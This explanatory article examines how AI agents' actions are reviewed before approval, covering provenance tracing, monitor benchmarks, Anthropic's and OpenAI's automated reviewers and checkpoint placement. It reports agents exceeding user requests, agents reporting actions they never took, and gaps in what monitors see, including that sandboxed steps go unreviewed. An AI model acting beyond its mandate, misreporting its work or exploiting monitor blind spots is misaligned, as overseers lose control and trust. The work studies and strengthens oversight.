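1. A program writes an alternative action that drops whatever the question is about. For the booking number, the alternative is to go ahead without settling on that number.
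2. A small language model receives the history and a choice between the real action and the alternative. The program calculates how sensitive the model's preference is to each token (a word or part of a word) in the history.
3. The program gives more weight to tokens whose meaning is close to the question.
4. It adds up the weights within each step and divides by the square root of the number of tokens, so that long steps don't win on length alone.

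The weight of token i is

wᵢ = aᵢ · exp(Rᵢ / τ)

where aᵢ is the sensitivity, Rᵢ is the similarity to the question, and τ sets the balance between them. Three small models rank the steps separately. If all three put the same step first, that step is the answer, and otherwise another small model chooses from their top candidates. The method never needs access to the model that ran the agent, which is useful because companies keep many of those models closed.

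Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,041 questions about simulated runs and compared it with asking larger models directly. Their method named the right source for 64.5% of the questions, against 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models. It also took less time, about 7 seconds per question against 10.5 for the fastest commercial model. The comparison doesn't include the newest models, and the averages hide large differences between types of question:

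| Question | Liu and colleagues' method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this parameter come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to the action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to this unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The approver of the cartridge order needs the question about parameters answered, and the new method does worst on that question. In 73% of its errors there, it picked a later mention of the value instead of the first. For example, one agent found a customer's postcode in an order record at step 12 and used it again at step 17, and the method named step 17. The same mistake in the cartridge run would produce "F-200 comes from the catalogue filter", which wouldn't help the approver. Accuracy rose to 51.5% when the final model chose from longer lists of candidates on every such question. Some questions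 also have more than one defensible answer, since reviewers queried the labelled source in 17.6% of the full set.

Recording a value's source when the agent first stores it would be more reliable than reconstructing it later. Wang and colleagues judged provenance to be the most direct remedy in 20 of their 95 failed runs, more than any other control. In most of those 20, an agent had made something up, and a rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected it. They judged this from the logs and didn't rerun the agents with such a rule.

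Attribution identifies the steps that support an action, so even perfect attribution would trace F-200 to last year's order and miss the facilities note, which counts against the action. Finding the note requires a separate search for any other value that the run contains for the same parameter. A program can do this fairly easily for model numbers, dates and addresses. It would have more trouble with a message such as "we replaced the dispensers in March", which casts doubt on F-200 without naming another model.

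### Finding choices that nobody mentioned

Working backwards from a parameter helps only if someone knows which parameter to ask about. Sun and colleagues studied the more open task of reading a run, or the code it produced, and picking out the decisions a user should verify. They call a model that does this a monitor. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three datasets of 100 software-engineering cases each:

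- SpecGAP removes four or five requirements from a task document and leaves the code unchanged. The monitor must find behaviour in the code that the document no longer specifies, such as how a test scores unanswered questions.
- SilentSwap leaves the document unchanged and alters five behaviours in the code, in ways that the existing tests don't detect. For example, a program that should accept only exact answers now accepts similar ones.
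- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had decided. The monitor sees the log up to just before the objection and must name the decision and cite one or two pieces of evidence for it.

FeedbackTrace comes closest to the problem of writing an approval request. In one example, an agent's clean-up step risks deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

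Sun and colleagues also propose arranging the material in an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. An ordinary program, without a language model, splits the log into numbered pieces of evidence, each either a paragraph the agent wrote or a tool call with its result. The program then groups each user demand with the agent's actions and response, sorts the groups by task, and links every piece to its place in the log. The monitor reads this arrangement instead of the raw log and decides what matters.

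Eight models served as monitors, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, all with their reasoning switched off or set to low. The scores run from 0 to 1. Two other language models judged the first three measures in this table, and a fixed rule determined the last:

| Measure | Raw material, average | With the graph, average | With the graph, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: identifies the missing requirements | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
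| SilentSwap: describes the changed behaviour | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace: names the decision the user objected to | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| FeedbackTrace: cites at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

So even the best monitor scored only about half marks for naming the decision the user later objected to. The task was easier than real monitoring in one respect, because the monitor's instructions stated that every log contained such a decision.

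Monitors with the raw log cited correct evidence less often in longer cases. Averaged over three of the models, they cited a correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of FeedbackTrace cases and 42% of the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest cases to 53%. Sun and colleagues also examined the FeedbackTrace failures of three models that used the graph. In every failure, the monitor had received all the relevant evidence but picked the wrong decision or misdescribed the right one, so retrieval wasn't the main obstacle.

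A separate test measured false alarms, using 50 logs that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that didn't. With the graph, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the first group and 16% of the second, while GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84%. In practice, few requests have a serious hidden problem. If 50 out of 1,000 did, GLM-5.3 would flag 27 of them and 152 of the others, so an approver would soon learn to ignore its warnings. Luna would flag 845 of the 1,000, too many to help an approver choose which to examine.

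The reference answers in FeedbackTrace come from users who noticed a problem and complained, so the dataset can't include decisions that no user noticed. Errors that users miss may also be harder for monitors to detect.

### When the agent writes the account

Asking an agent to summarize its run is easy, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared reports with logs and found that a report mentions only about one action in eleven. They also gave a language model only the agent's final report and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log, such as reading, writing and running commands. Its reconstructions averaged 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When a developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the report had left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the log, so a thin report is not a warning that something went wrong.

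Their finding that reports tend to resemble an abandoned plan rests on a measure of drift. Let R, P and L be the sequences of action types in the report, the plan and the log. LCS(R, X) is the length of the longest sequence that appears in both R and X in the same order. Then

C(R, X) = LCS(R, X) / |R|

drift = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but skips the tests. If it reports doing all three, every claim matches the plan, so C(R, P) is 1, but only two of the three match what it did, so C(R, L) is 2/3. The drift towards the plan is the difference, 1/3. Across 2,327 sessions the median drift was zero. Drift was negative when agents had kept to their plans and tended to rise the further they departed from them (correlation 0.55). The measure is coarse because a typical report makes only four claims, and it compares types of action without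 testing whether each claim is true.

This is a problem for an approver because the agent's account is least faithful when the run didn't go as intended. If the cartridge agent had planned to confirm the model with facilities but skipped that step, it might well report the confirmation anyway.

Nearly a third of the claims in the reports concerned outcomes, such as a bug being fixed, and some had no action to support them. One agent reported creating a request to merge its code, but the log contained only commands for inspecting earlier work. Another reported uploading its changes, although it had only checked their status. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each outcome to the action that verified it and marking outcomes that have no such action.

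Having a second model check the report only partly solves the problem. In a sample of 99 claims that simple rules couldn't match to the log, the checking model marked 67% as supported, while a person reading the same logs found support for 36%. The model clearly marked too many claims as supported, but the sample was not representative, so neither figure gives the overall rate of unsupported claims.

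It is better for software to copy whatever it can from the log, including the action's arguments, the user's words and the source of each value. The agent should write only what no log contains, mainly how it understood the task and what it assumed. This division doesn't cover contradicting evidence, which the agent may not know about.

### Omissions the agent cannot report

In Wang and colleagues' failed runs, agents acknowledged contradicting evidence but carried on in 19 cases, and never mentioned it in 41. The 19 cases should be fairly easy to fix by adding a line for conflicting evidence to the request form. The agent can report the evidence it acknowledged, provided the relevant part of the run is still in its working text.

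A blank line on a form helps much less with the other 41 agents, because an agent that attached no importance to the facilities note can honestly write "none". Some of the 41 may have noticed the evidence without mentioning it, since a log doesn't record everything a model registers, but an approver can't tell whether a "none" is honest or careless.

An agent can also notice an event but miss its consequences. In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, an agent compared a new search method with an old one on 24 problems. When part of the software failed, the agent switched to a backup and disclosed the switch. It didn't realise that the backup generated random numbers differently, which made the comparison unfair. With the review step in place, the agent compared the backup's code with the original, found the difference and reran the test as a fair comparison, which the new method still won.

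The review worked because it sent the agent back to specific evidence with a specific question. The same approach could expose some conflicts that would otherwise go unnoticed. An agent can easily answer "no" to "Is there any conflicting evidence?", but "List every cartridge model that appears in this run, with its source" makes it report F-210 even if it doesn't see why that matters. Sun and colleagues tested the review step on only five cases, each run once with the review and once without, so the evidence for it is thin.

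### Could this line change the decision?

A request that included every reliably sourced line would be too long to read carefully, so a line should go in only if it could change what the approver does. The cartridge order shows how to apply this test.

Let p be the approver's estimate of the chance that the order is wrong. As before, a right purchase gains $252 and a wrong one loses $348. Suppose the approver can also have a colleague look at the dispensers, which costs $20 of working time and settles the question. The three responses are then worth

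approve: 252 − 600p

check first: 252(1 − p) − 20

refuse: 0

Approving is best when p is below about 6%, checking is best between that and 92%, and refusing is best above 92%. If about 5% of the requests that look fine are wrong, p starts just inside the range where approving is best.

Adding lines about the earlier steps can change p. If half of all wrong orders take the model number from an old order, but only one in ten right orders does, reading "F-200 comes from last year's order" raises p from 5% to 21%, so the approver should check. If 60% of wrong orders come with a conflicting note, but only 1% of right ones do, the facilities note alone raises p from 5% to 76%. "Compared three lots" is about as likely in a wrong order as in a right one, so it leaves p at about 5% and the approver doesn't need it.

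The responses available to the approver matter as much as the lines they see. If the approver could only accept or refuse, they would refuse only when the chance of error was above 42%, so a 21% chance would not change their decision. A "check this first" button makes provenance useful in cases where it would otherwise be clutter.

The words "final sale" pass the test for a different reason: they affect how much a wrong order would cost, not whether the order is wrong. If the shop took returns for $15, a wrong order would cost $15 instead of $348, and a $20 check would cost more than the mistake it might prevent. The approver could then ignore the note and buy the cartridges, as long as there was time to replace them.

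Sun and colleagues use a similar standard to label decisions that the agent must disclose. One ground for the label is that disclosure would probably change the user's choice. People can disagree about which decisions qualify. A model drafted the importance labels for FeedbackTrace, and reviewers kept only 75 of the 100.

Testing one line at a time can also go wrong, because lines that seem harmless separately may together be a good reason to stop, as with "F-200 comes from last year's order" and "facilities replaced the dispensers in March". Whoever selects the lines should therefore group them by parameter and test each group as a whole.

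### The cartridge request, rewritten

The original request was "Buy 12 F-200 cartridges, $348, arrives Thursday, final sale." This table applies the test to the lines that could go with it, for an approver who set the task:

| Candidate line | Keep? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The item, quantity, price and delivery date | Yes | The approver has to know what they are agreeing to |
| Final sale | Yes | It makes a check worth the cost |
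| F-200 comes from last year's order | Yes | It shows that the model number may be out of date |
| A facilities note lists F-210 for the new dispensers | Yes | It reveals the error |
| Nobody has checked the dispensers | Yes | It tells the approver how to settle the conflict |
| The user's original words | No | The approver wrote them |
| The filter removed all other models | No | The approver can infer this from the conflict over the model |
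| The agent compared three F-200 lots | No | It is equally likely in a right order |
| The price and date meet the limits | No | Software can check this and mention only a breach |

The lines that remain make a short packet:

> Approving this request would buy 12 F-200 cartridges for $348, arriving Thursday. The sale is final. The model number comes from last year's order, but a facilities note lists F-210 for the new dispensers. Nobody has checked the dispensers.

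The approver can approve, refuse or ask for a check, and can follow links to the old order and the note. The second line reveals the error even to someone who knows nothing about water filters. If space were very short, the last line could be cut, because the conflict over the model already gives the approver a reason to look at the dispensers.

The packet should depend on the approver. A colleague covering for the person who set the task should see the request in its original words, because otherwise they can't tell whether the order fits it. The facilities team member who installed the dispensers needs to see only "F-200".

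The packet also has to change when the agent's earlier steps change. In the run where the agent looked up the dispensers' manual and found that they take F-200, the second line would be "F-200 comes from the dispensers' manual; no other model appears in the run."

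## What automated reviewers are shown

An automated reviewer is a separate AI model that allows or blocks another agent's proposed actions. It can read a long log in seconds and doesn't start approving requests unread after the first few dozen, so its designers could show it the agent's whole run. Anthropic and OpenAI both released such a reviewer for their coding agents in 2026, but neither company showed it the whole run. They made opposite choices about whether to include the results that the agent's tools return, where a mistake like the wrong cartridge model would appear.

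### Auto mode: the user's words and the agent's commands

In its original design, Anthropic's auto mode handled each proposed action as follows:

1. Software allowed any tool that can't change anything, such as a file read or a search, and any action covered by a narrow rule the user had written.
2. It also allowed edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later through version control.
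3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and tasks handed to another agent, went to a language model. The model had to answer yes or no in a single token, and to block when in doubt.
4. If the answer was to block, the model read the same material again and reasoned step by step before making a final decision.
5. After a block, the agent received the reason and looked for a safer route. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, brought in the user.

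The reviewing model read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removed the agent's prose so that the agent couldn't argue for its own action. It also removed everything the tools had returned, because a web page or file can contain planted instructions. The model could still use earlier tool calls as context. If the agent wrote a script and later ran it, the model judged what was in the script rather than the harmless-looking command that started it.

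In the "cancel my job" case, this means the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or invented it. Anthropic handles this by treating anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The reviewer should then block the deletion even if the agent looked up the right job. The reviewer has more evidence when the agent started the job itself, because the command that started it is among the tool calls. Anthropic's current rules allow the agent to delete jobs it created earlier in the same session.

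Under those rules, the reviewer similarly blocks a command to delete a folder identified only by a variable if nothing the reviewer is shown gives the variable's value. The agent can clear the block by writing out the full path. The reviewer then knows which folder the agent will delete, but not why the agent chose it.

### Does more context help the reviewer?

Anthropic compared three sets of inputs on actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user asked for, which the company calls overeager:

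| Input | Result |
|---|---|
| Tool calls only | Missed the fewest dangerous actions, but blocked actions the user had plainly requested |
| User messages and tool calls | The version Anthropic chose |
| User messages, tool calls, agent's prose and tool results | Did worse on overeager actions than the chosen version |

Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and limits how much the agent's framing can influence the decision. It gives no figures for the comparison, and its set of real overeager actions contains only 52 examples, so one action changes the miss rate by about two percentage points.

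The comparison also can't show whether tool results would help a reviewer catch a mistaken belief. An overeager action, such as overwriting shared history when the user asked only for a tidy-up, is wrong because it exceeds the request. The reviewer can usually see this by comparing the command with the user's words, and Anthropic says the reviewer rarely needs tool results to do so. In the cartridge order, the purchase is the kind of action the user requested, and the only evidence of the error is in a file the agent read, so a reviewer that isn't shown tool results can't see it.

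### What Anthropic has added since

According to Anthropic's current documentation, the reviewer now also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that users write for a project, but no longer receives read-only lookups such as file reads and searches. If auto mode reviewed the cartridge purchase, the original version might have shown the reviewer that the agent opened last year's order, but not its contents. The current version would show the task and the purchase, but nothing about last year's order or the facilities note.

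Most of the additions are facts that ordinary software collects. Claude Code checks a codebase for unsaved changes before a command that could discard them, and tells the reviewer what it finds. Users can also install a script that attaches a note to a tool's result, and the reviewer reads the note as information from the application. The designers of a shopping agent could use the same approach to report every cartridge model that appears in the run.

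Some evidence suggests such facts help. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs to find cases the reviewer missed. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had seen some of the attacks, but in a set that Apollo withheld, the reviewer also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed. Anthropic changed the rules on handling data at the same time, so the improvement isn't due to context alone.

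Reviewers still lack facts that appear only in a tool's result. Anthropic's configuration guide gives the example of a command that looks up whether a repository is public. The agent receives the answer but the reviewer doesn't, and the reviewer treats the repository as private unless the address or something else it can read suggests otherwise. A user can fix this by stating that the repository is public.

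A user's instruction may also be missing from what the reviewer sees. Anthropic's reviewer reads instructions such as "don't push" (don't upload the changes) from the conversation each time it checks an action. If a long conversation is shortened to fit the model's limits, that message may be removed, and the restriction is then lost. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

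These descriptions apply to requests that Claude Code itself sends to the reviewer. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the agent's ordinary requests to its model, and the inputs to that review may differ.

### Auto-review: a short transcript with tool results

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, normally without network access. It has to ask before doing anything outside those limits. When Auto-review is on, a second Codex agent reviews the request, decides whether the action should run and gives a reason.

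OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what this reviewer typically receives: the exact request, the user's messages, the updates the agent has shown the user, and relevant tool calls with their results. The reviewer doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only checks, though it rarely does.

| Material | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible prose | No | Yes |
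| Earlier tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | Relevant ones |
| Tool results | No | Relevant ones |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Extra facts | From software and the user's scripts | From the reviewer's own occasional checks |

Auto-review could therefore trace a job number to the query that returned it. In the cartridge run, it could also see the facilities note, but only if the note is kept when the transcript is shortened. Whatever selects the relevant results would have to connect the note about new dispensers to the order for F-200 cartridges, which the agent failed to do. The reviewer would also see the agent's updates, which might describe F-200 as the model the dispensers take.

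When the reviewer refuses, the agent must find a safer approach or ask the user. The user can then approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer also reviews the retry and may still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

In early August 2026, Anthropic noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, so results from the spring may not describe the current version.

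### How often they stop dangerous actions

The companies have published these results for their own reviewers:

| Reviewer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | Missed 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands shown to paid testers | Blocked 89% |
| Auto mode | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees | Wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | Blocked 90.3% |
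| Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox at OpenAI | Approved 99.1% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products. OpenAI's dangerous cases are synthetic, while Anthropic took its 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. With only 52 cases, auto mode's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic reports that in the experiment with paid testers, the testers caught only six commands that auto mode allowed, so having both review every command would barely have improved on auto mode alone.

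The 99.1% approval rate in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) comes from comparing the reviewer's decisions with requests that OpenAI's own users had approved. People approve nearly everything, including some things they shouldn't, so the rate measures convenience and doesn't show that the reviewer was right.

Anthropic found that auto mode's quick yes-or-no check, used alone, missed 6.6% of overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower reading cut the share of harmless actions blocked to about 0.4%, but raised the miss rate to 17% because it cleared some overeager actions that the quick check had caught.

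In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic couldn't fix the problem by changing the reviewer's instructions without doing more harm than good. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, written for the launch, warns that the reviewer may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it has too little information about the environment. Under the current rules, to permit a dangerous action, a user must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite, and the permission normally covers one action.

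Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the sessions, and people who choose to approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work.

All these tests concern dangerous actions, such as leaking data or destroying someone's work. None measures how often a reviewer catches an action that, like the F-200 order, is permitted and normally harmless but based on a false belief.

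### Steps that nobody reviews

Trębacz and colleagues use a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI to illustrate how Auto-review divides the work. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

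They warn that the reviewer never sees what a model does inside the sandbox, and they mainly have in mind a model that deliberately hides its intentions. An agent can also make an honest mistake there without review, such as misreading a file and building a plan on the misreading. If it later asks to leave the sandbox, the reviewer may receive some of those steps as background, but by then the agent has already chosen an action.

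The sandbox also limits what an action can reach, but it doesn't ensure that the action can be undone. An agent with permission to edit a folder may be able to delete the only copy of a file there without asking. Auto mode handles this case better because it blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session unless the user has authorised it.

### When one agent hands work to another

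If the main agent tells a helper to "buy twelve F-200 cartridges", a reviewer that watches only the helper would mistake that instruction for the user's request and find that the purchase matches it.

Anthropic therefore has the reviewer check the task before the helper starts, while the reviewer can still recognise it as the main agent's choice. The reviewer then checks the helper's actions as it would the main agent's, and looks over the helper's full action history at the end. If something looks wrong then, the main agent still gets the helper's report, but with a warning at the top. Anthropic has since extended the final check to the report itself and added a review of the messages agents send each other.

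A reviewer that checks at the handover still uses the user's words as the standard. It can see that the user never mentioned F-200, but without tool results it can't see that the facilities note lists another model.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Auto mode and Auto-review judge one action at a time. Researchers have also built reviewers that read a whole run, usually after it has ended, to find the error. A reviewer that did this reliably could show an approver the line that contains the error.

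In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) tested this on 102 failed runs by coding agents, which averaged 52 steps. Two people labelled the earliest step whose correction would have let the run succeed, and a third settled disagreements. To check the labels, the researchers corrected the labelled step in 30 of the runs and let the agent continue, and all 30 runs then succeeded.

The TrajAudit system first reads the failed test and guesses which phase of the work caused the failure. It then hides the tool results of about 95% of steps, keeping only those that contain a code change or a word such as "error" or "fail". A language model reads what is left and reopens hidden results as needed, about a fifth of them.

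TrajAudit identified the exact step in 52.0% of runs, compared with 30.4% for the next-best method. Without the hiding, its accuracy fell to 38.2%, which supports Anthropic's view that extra material can distract a reviewer. But its rule for what to keep suits programming better than shopping. The note "new dispensers take F-210" contains no error message, so TrajAudit would hide it until the model had some reason to look.

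TrajAudit did worst on early errors. When the error fell in the first fifth of a run, its accuracy was 19% to 26%, depending on the language model, compared with 54% to 57% for errors near the middle. Of the steps it named wrongly, 81% came after the true one, by an average of 14.5 steps. Wang, Xie and Huo explain that an agent with a flawed plan may behave consistently from the start, so the log has no point where good work turns bad. In these cases, TrajAudit tends to pick the step where the plan first appears in the code or where its effects become obvious.

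In the cartridge run, a reviewer with this tendency might blame the catalogue filter at step 3 instead of the false belief behind it. The approver would also have less information than TrajAudit, because nothing has failed yet before a purchase, while TrajAudit starts with a run known to have failed and the failed test. Without the initial guess based on that test, TrajAudit's accuracy was 34.3%.

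### Following a claim through the run

Research agents leave a different kind of log, full of failed searches and of guesses that the agent soon drops. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 such runs and divided each into spans, groups of consecutive steps with a common purpose, such as checking one source. Experts marked the spans in which an agent introduced or relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected its answer. They didn't count failed searches or mistakes that the agent corrected.

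The researchers selected 1,000 runs with at least one error and asked language models to find the marked spans. Models that simply read the whole run scored 22% to 34% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. They identified the first error in only 10% to 16% of runs.

The researchers' own system, DRIFT, follows the agent's claims instead of judging each span separately:

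1. It lists each claim that matters to the outcome, where the claim first appears, where the agent starts to rely on it, and which later spans use it.
2. It checks whether the run supports the claim directly, weakly or not at all, or contradicts it.
3. It marks the spans where the agent relied on a badly supported or contradicted claim.

For the cartridge order, the list would include "the dispensers take F-200", which appears at step 1 and starts to matter at step 3, when the agent filters the catalogue. Last year's order weakly supports the claim, but the facilities note contradicts it. An approver could use that entry with little change.

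DRIFT raised F1 to between 48% and 55%, but found the first error in only 20% to 24% of runs, and in at most 12% of the harder ones. It often detects that a run depends on something unsupported without finding where the problem began. This may be enough for approval, because an approver who learns that the run contradicts F-200 can refuse without knowing which step introduced the contradiction.

Every run in the test contained an error, so the results don't show how often DRIFT would flag a run without one. In the full collection, Wang, Feng and colleagues found errors in 36.9% of the runs that ended with the right answer, so a reviewer that rejected every run with an error would reject many correct answers.

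### Did the whole run do what the user asked?

A reviewer can also judge a run as a whole without locating the error. In *AGENTHORIZON*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested this with recordings of people doing long computer tasks, typically about 120 steps. Each person carried out two closely related instructions, and the researchers also paired each recording with the other instruction. In these swapped pairs, the run looks competent and complete but doesn't do what the instruction says. In one, the instruction called for a triangle in a logo, but the person drew a pentagon, then coloured and exported it as requested.

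After review, the collection contained 523 matching pairs and 850 mismatched ones. On the 528 hardest pairs, GPT-5.5, run through Codex, had the highest balanced accuracy, at 80.9%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good runs accepted and the share of bad runs rejected, so guessing would score 50%. The test doesn't include the newest models.

GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% when it received the full run in a single request. With Codex, it could search the record and choose which screenshots to open. But Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, scored higher with the full run (77.6%) than with tools (70.4%). The two setups also differ in other ways, so the results don't show whether letting the model choose its evidence caused the difference in either model's scores.

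Without the user's instruction, Qwen could not tell matching runs from mismatched ones and judged 98.9% of both successful. Human readers in earlier experiments similarly accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. Even with the instruction, the models had most trouble identifying harmful side effects. In one run, the agent did the requested work but also posted to an all-staff channel, which the instruction hadn't asked for. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run and GPT-5.5 rejected it. Missing such side effects is a serious weakness in a reviewer of final actions, because a sent message is irreversible.

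Similar overall scores can hide very different behaviour. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, 80 of them wrong, the two best setups for these models would do the following at the rates Lù and colleagues measured on the hardest pairs:

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Wrong actions stopped | Right actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 80.9% | 72 of 80 | 259 of 920 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B with the full run | 77.6% | 49 of 80 | 57 of 920 |

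GPT-5.5 would be the better choice only if a wrong action did about nine times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Both models would probably do better on ordinary requests, because the researchers chose pairs that three other models had trouble judging. On the easier pairs, both scored above 92%.

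## Asking for approval earlier

Automated reviewers had most trouble finding errors near the start of a run. Instead of adding more to the last request, developers can have the agent ask while the log is short and a mistake is still cheap to correct. There are four natural points for this:

| Point in the run | What the person decides | In the cartridge order |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, before the run | What the agent may do, must ask about or must never do | "Never buy on final sale without proof that the item fits" |
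| Plan approval, before the agent acts | Whether the intended course of action is right | "Take the model from last year's order, compare lots, buy the cheapest that arrives by Friday" |
| A question, when the agent assumes something | Which fact or reading is correct | "Last year's order says F-200. Is that still the right model?" |
| A stop, when the candidate set shrinks | Which options stay in | "The filter leaves only F-200. The best option it removes is twelve F-210s for $372" |

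The agent can still go wrong after any of these, so the final request is still necessary. Each one also interrupts someone or takes up their time beforehand.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out where to put such interruptions. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for five tasks, including booking travel, filling an online cart and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. In four of the tasks, participants checked the work only at the end. Seven of the eight disliked this, but checking every step didn't appeal either, and one said they would rather do the task themselves.

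When a result was wrong, people usually went through the same four stages:

1. Confirmation: they compare the result with what they wanted.
2. Diagnosis: if it is wrong, they go through the steps from the beginning until they find the first error.
3. Correction: they tell the agent what to do differently.
4. Redo: they wait while the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis, and 33 went on to correction. In five trials, participants failed to identify an error. Three of those involved a cooking game, where participants noticed something was wrong but overlooked the original mistake because the agent kept going and they expected it to correct itself.

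### Where to put the checks

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that chooses the checkpoints with the lowest expected time. They assume that the result is clearly right or wrong, that the user doesn't know the task well and so has to review it from the start, that an error spoils the steps that follow it, and that once the user has verified a step, everything before it is correct.

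Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. If each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the expected time to finish the task correctly is

T[i, j] = c + P · V[j] + Σ qₘ · (d(m − i) + f + r(j − m + 1) + V[m − 1])

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and

- c is the time the user needs to confirm the result at a checkpoint;
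- P is the chance that the agent gets every step from i + 1 to j right;
- qₘ is the chance that the first error falls at step m;
- d is the time to inspect one step, f the time to correct the agent, and r the time the agent needs to redo one step;
- V[k] is the lowest expected time from step k onwards, given that everything up to k is right. It is zero once the user has confirmed the last step.

If the check finds no error, the user spends time c confirming and continues from j. If the first error was at step m, the user inspects m − i steps, corrects the agent, waits for it to redo j − m + 1 steps, and continues from the last good step. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the best next checkpoint from each possible starting point. In simulations, more reliable agents got fewer checks. With 99% accuracy per step, a 16-step task got a single check, at the end. Clusters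 of unreliable steps got more checks, and checks were further apart when confirmation took longer.

The cartridge order makes a small example if it has just two stages. In the first, the agent settles on a model, and it gets this right with probability p₁. In the second, it finds and chooses a lot, and gets that right with probability p₂. There will be a check at the end, and the question is whether to add one after the first stage. Comparing T[0, 1] with T[0, 2], most terms cancel, and the extra check saves time if

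(1 − p₁)r + p₁(1 − p₂)d > p₁c

The first term on the left is the second-stage work the agent avoids redoing when the model was wrong. The second is the time the user saves by not re-inspecting the first stage when only the lot was wrong. The term on the right is the extra confirmation. It counts only when the first stage was right, because otherwise the early check finds the error that the final check would have found.

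Suppose p₁ is 90%, p₂ is 95%, confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a stage takes 5, and the second stage takes the agent a minute. The early check then saves 6.2 seconds on average but adds 9, so it isn't worth making. If the second stage takes two minutes, the saving rises to 12.2 seconds and the check is worth making. The saving equals the added time when the second stage takes about 88 seconds.

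### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent on three kinds of task: shopping (8 steps), image editing (12 steps) and the cooking game (16 steps). Each person supervised each kind twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a check only at the end. The simulation fixed the agent's speed and planted one error in each of these runs, at the same place in both versions. Each person also had one run without an error, so that they couldn't count on finding one.

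Average completion time fell by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. It fell by 17.4% for shopping, 7.5% for image editing and 15.6% for the game. People spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. The extra checks cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

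Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. More than three-quarters disagreed that the extra checks disrupted their work.

The time saving was measured on runs that all contained an error. At the accuracy rates Zhou and colleagues used to place the checks, about a third of runs would have no errors, and an extra check would only add time to those runs. The average saving in real use would therefore be smaller, and smaller still with more reliable agents. The saving from an early check also depends on when errors usually happen, which varies widely between web research and customer service.

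Participants could open every earlier step during the single check at the end, so it wasn't final-only approval. The experiment shows that people correct a faulty run faster with intermediate checks, but not that they catch errors they would otherwise have missed.

### When nobody can redo the last step

In the model, only time counts, the agent can redo any mistake, and users recognise every wrong result at a checkpoint. If users also recognised every wrong purchase, one check just before payment would stop every wrong order. Earlier checks would only save time, so the possibility of losing $348 would hardly affect where the checks went.

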